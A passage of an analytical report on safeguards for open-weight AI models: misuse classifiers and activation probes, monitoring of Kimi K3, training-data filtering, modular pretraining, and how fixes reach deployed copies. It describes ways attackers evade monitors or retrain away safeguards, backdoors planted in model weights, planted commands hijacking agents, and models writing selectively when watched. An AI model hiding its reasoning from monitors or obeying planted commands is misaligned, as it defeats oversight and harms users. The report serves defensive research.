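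This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. To check a 200-token message against a 2,000-token policy, the model has to read 2,200 tokens, 11 times the length of the message, and then write out its reasoning. OpenAI warned that the method can be too slow and compute-intensive to use on all of a platform's content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still be more accurate on complex risks. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what a similar in-house model should examine. Even so, it said safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

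Because the weights are public, a host can run gpt-oss-safeguard without sending its customers' messages to OpenAI. An attacker can also download the model and look for wording that gets past it, although this would be less useful if the attacker didn't know the host's policy. The policy doesn't have to be limited to serious harm, so a host in China could write one that forbids criticism of the government.

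### Probes that read activations

Probes need the least computation of any kind of check because they reuse calculations the model has already done. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. Researchers give it many texts about cats, average the activations and get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. These averages define a direction. To measure how far a new text's activations point that way, the probe multiplies them by the matching averages and adds the results. A text with activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] would score 0.665, so it is probably about cats, while one with [0.1, 0.9, 0] would score only 0.08.

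To detect misuse, researchers instead fit the direction to harmful and harmless conversations. They can use the same loss as for a text classifier, and the model's weights don't change.

Kimi K2 Thinking represents each token at each layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. A simple probe on one layer therefore needs about 14,000 multiplications and additions per token. A separate classifier with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion, more than a million times as many.

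Capturing the activations takes more work. *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying the insides of models, had to modify SGLang, the software running Kimi K2 Thinking, to capture that model's activations. A model this large is divided among several processors, each of which calculates part of a layer's result, so Goodfire captured the activations at the points where the processors combine their work. A host has to do this engineering before it can use even a very simple probe.

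Probes may also detect misuse that a text classifier misses. If a customer encodes a request, a small classifier may not understand it, but the main model has to work out the meaning to answer, and its activations may reveal that meaning. Reading the model's written reasoning is less dependable. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect someone is watching. Booth also reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user.

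Google also runs misuse probes on versions of Gemini open to the public. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), whose findings informed them, describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which Google tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones, which is a serious problem for agents.

Long conversations are difficult to monitor by combining a probe's scores in simple ways. Suppose a probe scores each token, and 200 tokens in a conversation of 100,000 are clearly harmful. Averaging the scores would almost hide the harmful tokens, because they make up only 0.2% of the text. Using the highest score would keep them visible, but an error on any one of the 100,000 tokens could then cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the alarm, 63% of harmless conversations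 of that length would trigger it. Google's researchers designed new kinds of probe for long inputs and found that the probes also needed varied training data. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once, so a host would need to test its probes on far longer conversations than most chatbots have.

A probe is also tied to one set of weights. If a host installs a new version of K3 or a customer's fine-tuned derivative, the same idea may produce different activations, so the probe needs retesting and perhaps retraining. A text classifier can usually monitor the new model unchanged. Because K3's weights are public, attackers can also train their own probe on it and use that as a stand-in for the host's. The host can keep its probe secret and replace it regularly, but attackers can still compute the model's activations from the weights.

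### Goodfire's monitoring of Kimi K3 and the base rate

K3's own safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests, so it was an obvious candidate for outside monitoring. In October 2026 Goodfire introduced monitoring for K3 on Baseten. Secondary accounts first reported that the monitoring caught 94% of bad sessions and raised false alarms on 8.7% of good ones. Later accounts gave 93% and 5.5%.

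The practical value of both pairs depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad. Suppose that out of a million sessions, 1,000 are bad and 999,000 are good.

| | First figures | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions caught | 940 | 930 |
| Bad sessions missed | 60 | 70 |
| Good sessions flagged | about 86,900 | about 54,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.1% | 1.7% |

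The later version misses ten more bad sessions but wrongly flags about 32,000 fewer good ones, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for most hosts. Even so, about 59 of its flags would be wrong for each one that was right. If the host blocked every flagged session, about one good session in 18 would fail. Few businesses would put up with that, so a flag can only be a reason to look more closely.

The assumed base rate matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. If only ten sessions in a million were bad, there would be about 5,900 false alarms for every correct one. The base rate for attempts to build biological weapons could easily be that low or lower, but it may be much higher for ordinary scams or malware requests.

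### What a second check has to achieve

The usual solution is to run a cheap check on everything and a more careful one on whatever it flags. The odds that a flagged session is bad are

odds after = odds before × (share of bad sessions flagged ÷ share of good sessions flagged)

With Goodfire's later figures, the odds start at 1 to 999. The monitor multiplies them by 0.93 ÷ 0.055, or about 17, which makes them roughly 1 to 59. For half of the final flags to be right, the second check has to multiply the odds by another 59. If it recognises 90% of the bad sessions it receives, it can wrongly confirm only 1.5% of the good ones:

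| Target for the final flags | Good sessions the second check may wrongly confirm | Final result per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Half are right | 1.5% | 837 bad and 837 good sessions flagged |
| Nine in ten are right | 0.17% | 837 bad and 93 good sessions flagged |

The two checks together would catch 83.7% of bad sessions, because the second can't recover anything the first missed.

These error rates are harder to achieve than they look. The only legitimate sessions that reach the second check are those the first wrongly flagged, and many of them will involve security research or other work that resembles misuse. A classifier that wrongly flags 1.5% of ordinary traffic could flag a much larger share of these sessions. The second check should therefore use different information from the first, such as the full text of the session or the customer's stated purpose. A probe can also help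 by showing a larger model which passages to read closely.

The arrangement saves a great deal of computing and human work. Running a second model as large as the first on every session would double the computing, but the later monitor flags only 5.6% of sessions, so running the second model on those alone would add about 5.6%. At five minutes per session, a person would need about 4,700 hours per million sessions to review everything the monitor flags, compared with 140 hours to review the 1,674 sessions that remained after a second check with the first target.

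Existing systems suggest that low error rates are possible. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports the best accuracy for the computing power used when a probe works alongside a language model with written instructions. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares Google's system with the second version of Anthropic's classifiers, which also uses probes and two stages. Anthropic reports that this version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of a single-stage classifier. It targets a narrow range of severe harms, so a host that wanted to catch every kind of misuse should expect more false alarms.

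A host can also combine flags from one customer's sessions. If false alarms were independent, about 1.5% of innocent customers would be flagged in three or more of ten sessions, compared with almost everyone who misused the model in all ten. But false alarms aren't independent, since someone who tests corporate networks for a living might set off the monitor every day. The host should therefore ask about a customer's work before closing an account over repeated flags. When the customer is an app company, thousands of users may share one account, and the host may have to ask the company which of them was responsible.

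### Who is covered

A host's safeguards cover everyone who uses the model through that host, including careless users and people who don't know which model their app relies on. They also make repeated attempts at misuse riskier, because a jailbreak that works 1% of the time is much less useful to someone who may lose their account after being flagged a few times. Cooperative customers may welcome monitoring if it also warns them when a planted command has hijacked their agent.

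Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Some companies choose open weights so that no supplier reads their data. A probe can discard the activations and keep only a score, but a second check needs the conversation itself. A host could let customers with sensitive data run that check on their own machines, but would then have to trust them to report misuse.

None of these measures affects people who run the weights privately. A determined customer can also move to a host that doesn't monitor, or split a job among several hosts so that none sees enough to become suspicious.

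The benefit therefore depends on how much open-weight use goes through hosts, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable public estimate. ABI Research's *Baseten Builds a Distribution Channel for Specialized Model Labs* repeats Baseten's claim that its token volume grew 40-fold in a year. This suggests that hosting is growing, but private use may have grown too. OpenRouter's data covers only hosted traffic, and Hugging Face's download counts don't show how much the downloaded models are used.

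Large models are expensive to run, which pushes ordinary users towards hosts. If the eight processors that Baseten needs for one copy of K3 each rented for $5 an hour, running them all year would cost about $350,000. The same money would buy about 320 million tokens a day from a host at a hypothetical price of $3 per million. Only organisations with very heavy use or strict secrecy requirements have much reason to run K3 themselves.

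The same prices are a weaker barrier to misuse. An attacker who needed K3 for one day could rent the eight processors for $960, if they were available and the attacker could set up the model. That price would deter someone who wanted help with a petty scam, but not a well-funded criminal group or a government. Smaller models need no host. If models that run on a consumer graphics card stay within a year of the best systems, monitoring by hosts can restrict casual access to a new level of ability for about a year at most. After that, people can get the same ability on their own computers.

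## What only training before release can do

When someone runs a model privately, only safeguards in the weights can restrain them, and tampering removes most of the safeguards that developers add to a finished model. Before release, a developer can also keep a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

An attacker can restore knowledge that a model was trained to suppress more easily than teach it knowledge it never had. Suppose a model has learned 10,000 facts about viruses and its developer then trains it to suppress them. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples may be enough to undo the suppression and bring back thousands of other facts, including ones the attacker didn't know. If the model never learned the facts, fine-tuning can teach it only what is in the attacker's text and what it can work out from that, so the attacker has to find text on everything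 the model needs to know. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, but so far it has mostly hidden it.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models.

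Pretraining data can include hundreds of millions of documents, so the team needed a filter that used little computation. They used a Llama model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A simple program then approved every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could separate dangerous material from ordinary biology in the rest. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

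The team compared two filters. The strict one removed every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. The lighter one filtered the pretraining documents in the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5%. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some text more than once to reach the same total as the unfiltered one.

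The team tested what the models had learned with the biology questions from WMDP, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, which measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the choices together. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text.

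Filtering caused no visible loss in the model's common sense, reading or knowledge of 53 academic subjects outside biology. The team also tested school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap with the removed material. The model could therefore lack knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs and that these tests didn't measure.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

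O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology documents that had supplied the word list. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. The team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, which couldn't have taught them the answers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models' scores didn't change.

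The attack with biology documents took about 17 hours on two accelerators, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour each. The team accepts that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more, but expects data to be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to collect than these fairly harmless substitutes. The cost might stop an individual, but it would be a minor obstacle for a government weapons programme with its own biologists.

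O'Brien and colleagues compared these attacks with those in earlier work and found them the most extensive, but they were testing their own defence. They have published their models, so outsiders can test them, as outsiders did with TAR. The models are weak for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP biology test, and never taught the models to act as chatbots or agents.

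### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using information about it in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

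O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. This is less reassuring when the model is stronger, because it might explain the paper to a novice or combine it with others. Kimi K3's million-token limit allows about 100 papers of 10,000 tokens each. Experiments on a model with 6.9 billion weights can't show how much a model like K3 could do with that many papers in its prompt.

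The team also had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents to include false information, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. The filtered models often did better on the biology tests afterwards, perhaps because the altered text still familiarised them with the subject and helped them guess.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge. Their explanation is untested, but if it is right, filtering would do little against autonomy misuse.

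### Directing dangerous knowledge into removable modules

Filtering withholds knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for approved laboratories, but would have to pay for pretraining twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get both models from one training run. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic, which also provided computing power.

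Each layer of a language model contains a large block of weights called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a much smaller module for each sensitive subject. If h is the list of activations that reaches the block, the output is

core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where each E is a module, and each m is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off.

The developer labels the training text by subject before training starts. For a batch of virology papers, the program switches on the core and the virology module, has the model predict each token, and calculates how the weights should change. It always updates the virology module, but in the main experiments it updated the rest of the model only half the time. As a result, the module stored much of the knowledge from those papers.

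When a batch is ordinary text, the program updates the core and usually leaves the modules off. In one such batch out of five, it also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

After training, the developer can switch on only the modules a customer is allowed to use. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the files, because anyone with the files could switch those modules back on.

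The core of a GRAM model still learns some virology, because it is also trained on some of the virology papers. Training it on fewer of them would separate the knowledge better but make the whole model slightly worse, because sensitive texts also teach general skills. A developer has to balance separation against overall performance, whereas a perfect filter would keep the papers out altogether.

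### GRAM's results

Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's total training computation needed for it to predict a kind of text as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means that the tested model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

They began with a model with 26 million weights, trained on children's stories. They treated four topics, including alien encounters, as if they were dangerous. The table compares GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method. For the last column, they retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 short samples of each removed topic.

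| Method | Ordinary stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did about as well as filtering, while retraining almost completely reversed MaxEnt. The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering because stories about aliens have much in common with other children's stories.

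The team then trained models with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again came close to filtering and resisted retraining better than MaxEnt. Its results were also close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

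Larger models seemed to resist retraining better partly because the attack stayed the same size. The attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens on each subject. By the proportions Roland and colleagues give, that was about 22% of what the smallest model had seen on the subject in training, but only 0.2% of what the largest had seen. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 300 times as much distinct text in their attack. Roland and colleagues say an attacker with substantially more data or computing power should expect to recover some of the ability.

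GRAM's most distinctive advantage over filtering appeared when labels were missing. The team removed half the labels and, for filtering, treated the unlabelled text as ordinary. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. They think once a module has specialised in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This could be valuable in practice because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

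A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were present. In this method, the developer trains a model on filtered text, freezes it and trains a separate adapter for each sensitive subject. The developer could then publish the filtered model and give the virology adapter only to approved laboratories. But GRAM worked better when several subjects were switched on together.

Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can do anything dangerous, and the researchers don't know whether the separation would remain after the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The cybersecurity test is also weaker than it sounds, because the module learned from research papers while the core learned from ordinary code. Writing exploits depends heavily on general coding skill, so the test shows little about how removing the module would affect a model's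 ability to write them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried filtering on a full-sized commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found cybersecurity texts and vulnerability-research tasks in reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning that often uses more specialised text. Moonshot removed the material from both phases and kept the general coding data.

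On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%. Filtering therefore doubled the share of problems the model failed to solve, but the model still solved most of them. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, and that nobody had independently verified the results.

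K3.1 Pro is a poor example of a model that never learned to hack. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so it started from weights that could already carry out cyberattacks. The filtering limited how much more it learned about hacking. An attacker might close the remaining gap by training the model on the kind of tasks Moonshot removed, but the two scores don't show how much training that would take.

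Moonshot says that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published a benchmark table that supports the claim as Moonshot worded it:

| Model | ExploitBench | Moonshot's internal exploit test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | No score |
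| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | No score |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | No score |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No score | 85.7 |

A model can be less capable than the closed frontier and still be the most dangerous model available to download. On the internal test, filtering put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead of above it. If the weights of that DeepSeek version are public, filtering may have kept Moonshot from increasing the maximum harm an attacker could do, at least until someone retrains K3.1 Pro. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scored well above GLM-5.3. The original K3 scored 32% when CAISI and UK AISI tested it, but the set-ups may differ too much to measure the improvement.

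Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, the deadline it had promised to meet, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also confirmed the release. IT之家 reported the release along with an independent ranking by the testing company Arena, based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which people used the model as an agent. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall. The ranking measures how well the model serves its users, so it doesn't test Moonshot's cybersecurity claims. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can repeat the exploit tests and measure how quickly retraining improves the scores.

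### What an outsider could do with published weights

Developers have to filter data before training on it, so filtering can't be applied to K3's existing weights. GRAM has the same limitation. An outsider could add a virology module to K3, but K3's existing knowledge of virology would still be spread through the rest of the model. Getting a model that had never learned virology would require training a new one.

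Anyone rebuilding K3 would first need training data. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists weights, a technical report and some supporting software, but no training data. An outsider would therefore have to collect and filter other text, and the new model might be worse than K3. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with training data, would be easier to rebuild.

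The computation needed for pretraining is roughly

6 × weights used per token × tokens of text

For one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, this comes to 2.3 × 10²² calculations. An accelerator doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take about 16,000 hours and cost $48,000. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. Training a model of that design on 30 trillion tokens would take about 13 million accelerator-hours, or $39 million, not counting staff, failed runs and later training.

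Distillation could let the new model learn from K3 as well as from text. If the two models were the same size, running K3 on the same filtered text to provide answers would add about a third to the computation. The new model might then need much less text, but nobody has shown how much less at this scale. O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues tested distillation on models of at most 500 million weights, with attacks of at most 500 steps. The outsider would also have to filter dangerous facts out of K3's answers.

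An outsider could more easily copy what Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, which also started from K3's weights. A company that trains K3 further can leave exploit tasks out of its own data. It would still need at least 560 accelerators for full fine-tuning, plus practice tasks in every field it wanted to improve.

| Approach | Data | Computation | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a small model on filtered text | Public text | About 16,000 accelerator-hours | Ignorance of a chosen area of biology, in a weak model |
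| Pretrain a model of K3.1 Pro's size | Perhaps 30 trillion filtered tokens | About 13 million accelerator-hours | Possibly the same in a strong model, but untested |
| Distil K3 into a new model of equal size | Filtered text and filtered answers from K3 | Up to 17 million accelerator-hours with the same amount of text | Possibly more of K3's skills, but untested at this size |
| Train K3 further on filtered data | New text and practice tasks | At least 560 accelerators | Smaller gains in dangerous skills, with existing ones left in place |

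A government or a group of large companies could afford any of these. But K3 is already free to download, so few people would have a reason to switch unless the new model was as useful.

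## Whether fixes reach the copies in use

Few companies will pay to build a replacement for Kimi K3, so people who depend on it need someone to find its faults, fix them and deliver the fixes. In July 2026, a group of technology companies claimed in an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams".

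The claim supports releasing weights only if four conditions hold: more people find faults than would with a closed model, someone repairs them, the repairs reach those who run the model, and defenders gain more than attackers. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the next. For example, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, but nobody seems to have published a corrected version.

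### The letter, Amodei's reply and commercial interests

NVIDIA's copy of the letter, dated 24 July, lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike. Cybersecurity Dive later counted 76 companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI developer to decline. The signatories concede that modified versions of a published model are "difficult to trace or reverse". That weakens their claim about remediation, because a team that can't trace a modified version can't tell its users about a fix.

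Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July. He agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, and he opposed banning them. But he rejected the assumption that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety testing before release, and he would use the results to judge whether open models are riskier.

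Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, whoever made them. Baseten sells access to K3 and GLM 5.3, including through Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic sells closed models and, Axios reports, is heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers gain when regulators scrutinise open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, where rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. Amodei accepts that a ban would protect American AI companies, but says this has never been his goal.

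These interests don't fully explain who signed. Google and OpenAI earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, and OpenAI signed within days of Axios describing it as united with Anthropic against open models. Signing a letter also requires very little of a company. The signatories' record of finding flaws, repairing them and delivering the fixes is better evidence for their claim than the number of signatures.

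### More people do find faults

There is good evidence that open weights help outsiders find flaws. Outsiders discovered R1's insecure code, the return of censorship in compressed copies of R1 1776 and the weakness of TAR's safeguards by running or retraining downloaded weights. The UK AI Security Institute also lists widespread red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, as a benefit of open weights.

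Outsiders could not do some of this research on a closed model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes BadEngram, an attack from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe. Some newer models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, have a built-in memory for recalling information from training. The researchers showed that altering about 0.02% of a model's weights could plant a lasting backdoor in this memory. Companies that use such models now know to check this memory.

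The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation similarly argues in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that everyone can see flaws in open models, which allows people to fix them. But a flaw in a model can't be seen the way a missing line of code can. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that people can download a model without being able to audit it.

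Even code that anyone can read may go unchecked. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Few people were looking for flaws, though many could have found it. Testers probably check the most popular models just as unevenly, and the thousands of derivatives hardly at all.

Closed models also get outside testing, as in the Gray Swan competition, and their developers can see how people use them. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned their accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy of K3. Open weights therefore help most with faults that researchers can provoke in a laboratory, while closed services have the advantage with faults that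 appear only in real use.

### Few organisations repair what others find

Repairs take longer to organise than tests and bring less publicity. When Nvidia and 36 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, it seemed likely to help. The alliance is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Its early members included Palantir, IBM and SpaceX, according to Semafor. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance passed 120 members within about a week, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined.

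Nvidia said the alliance would "work to remediate and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies", as quoted in Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact after rogue OpenAI cyberattack*. This could mean repairing open models or using them to repair ordinary software. Most of the members' contributions fit the second meaning or protect the system around a model. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists software that restricts what an agent can see and do, programs that scan code for flaws, a safety classifier from Mistral, and a system Uber uses to reconstruct what its agents did in more than 200,000 sessions a day.

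Such tools help even when nobody has repaired the model. For example, an agent without access to the payroll system can't leak salaries from it, even if the agent is easy to hijack. The contribution closest to a model repair is an evaluation published by Cognition, an AI coding company, of the alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones. NVIDIA says the evaluation shows that further training can reduce those risks, but gives no figures.

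The alliance's main proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting security incidents and near misses. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it with the system through which pilots confidentially report mistakes to NASA. The exchange would look for failures that recur across companies and publish tests and guidance to prevent them. It would cover both open and closed systems, and the draft recommends that no single company control its findings.

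Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's front page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, doubts that the alliance can easily validate what its members contribute, because open-source projects depend heavily on volunteers.

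Baseten's research group, Base Labs, has a plan that fits the second premise better. In *Our research agenda*, it promises a "safety stack" to address trigger words and censorship in open models, and to train them towards values "more aligned with American open-source". Baseten already hosts these models, so it could deliver a repair directly to its customers. But Base Labs (2026) lists only training research and what it calls decision models for October and November. It describes two of these models as having an "American backbone", which presumably means it built them on American base models. Building on American models avoids the suspicion attached to Chinese weights but does not repair those weights.

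Goodfire monitors K3 on Baseten without changing the weights. Hugging Face has published an account of the July attack on its systems and helped draft SAFE. No alliance appears to have repaired and reissued a model by December 2026.

| Organisation | Published by December 2026 | Repaired version of another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Tools from members, the SAFE draft | None announced |
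| Base Labs | Research plan, training research, decision models | None announced |
| Goodfire | Methods for reading activations, monitoring for hosted K3 | None announced |
| Hugging Face | Account of the July attack, part of the SAFE draft | None announced |
| Perplexity | R1 1776 | Yes, for political censorship |
| Microsoft | MAI-DS-R1 | Yes, for political censorship and safety |

Perplexity and Microsoft both signed the letter, so their repairs are the best evidence for its claim about remediation. Each company worked alone, over a year before the letter, on a model that had attracted enormous attention. Customers could see the censorship, so removing it also made commercial sense. A company that fixes an obscure weakness in a coding model has to pay for work that its competitors can use for free.

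Repairs also go out of date quickly. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3. An outside team that took two months to collect data, retrain K3 and test the result would have had about six weeks before many users moved on. Companies such as Red Hat solve this problem for Linux users for a fee. Red Hat maintains each major version of its Linux system for ten years, adding security fixes so that customers don't have to upgrade. No company seems to offer anything comparable for model weights, although hospitals and banks that choose open weights for stability might pay for it.

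### From a report to a running copy

Suppose a researcher discovers that Heron, an invented coding model, obeys commands hidden in the comments of a program it is editing. She first has to find someone to tell. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find and that don't share information with one another. Telling Heron's developer does not inform the hosts that serve the model or the companies that have fine-tuned it. Stanford CRFM's earlier *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard report form, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. SAFE might become that body, but its draft covers incidents and near misses, and a weakness found in a laboratory may be neither.

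She also has to decide when to publish. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often keep it secret for up to 90 days while the developer prepares an update. Some copies of Heron will never get the update, so she can't wait until every copy is fixed. Publishing would warn careful users but also help attackers target everyone else. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the developer and the largest hosts first, wait until the hosts have switched to the updated version, and then publish a test that other users can run on their own copies.

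The developer trains an adapter like Meta-SecAlign's, which might cost about $170 in computing, and spends longer checking for side effects. It then posts the adapter and a full set of corrected weights. Users need to know that these are genuine, since an attacker could upload a sabotaged "fix" and count on people installing it in a hurry. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery needed only a public dataset and a rented processor to plant a backdoor in a small Qwen model that made it leak a project's passwords and keys.

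Signing protects against such a substitution. The developer computes a hash of the weights file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the developer signed that exact file. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend signing in a joint paper, and advise companies to record an unsigned model as an open risk. Signing would also help if someone broke into the site that distributes the files. Hugging Face found no evidence that the July intruder had altered public models, but with signed files users could check this themselves.

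Like DoorDash's hash checks, a signature can't show that a file is safe, and the faulty version of Heron still has a valid signature. The developer could also publish a signed list of withdrawn versions, and the software that loads models could check the list each time. This would protect careless users too, if their software made the check by default. People who wanted the old version could turn the check off.

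Fixing a derivative takes more work. Let W be Heron's original weights, D the change that a bank made by fine-tuning the model on its own code, and F the developer's fix. The bank can try running W + D + F. The addition is easy, but the bank and the developer each trained their change on W alone, so the two may interfere. The bank has to test whether the fault remains and whether the model has lost any skill, and it may have to repeat its fine-tuning on W + F. It also has to learn that the fix exists. Hugging Face lets people who upload a derivative name its base model, which gives the developer a partial list of whom to warn, but the list leaves out any bank that never uploads its model.

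Many people run compressed copies that volunteers made, and someone has to make new ones from the corrected weights. Compression can round away small changes, which probably caused the problem with R1 1776. The developer can reduce this risk by distributing the adapter separately. A layer then computes

Q(W)x + BAx

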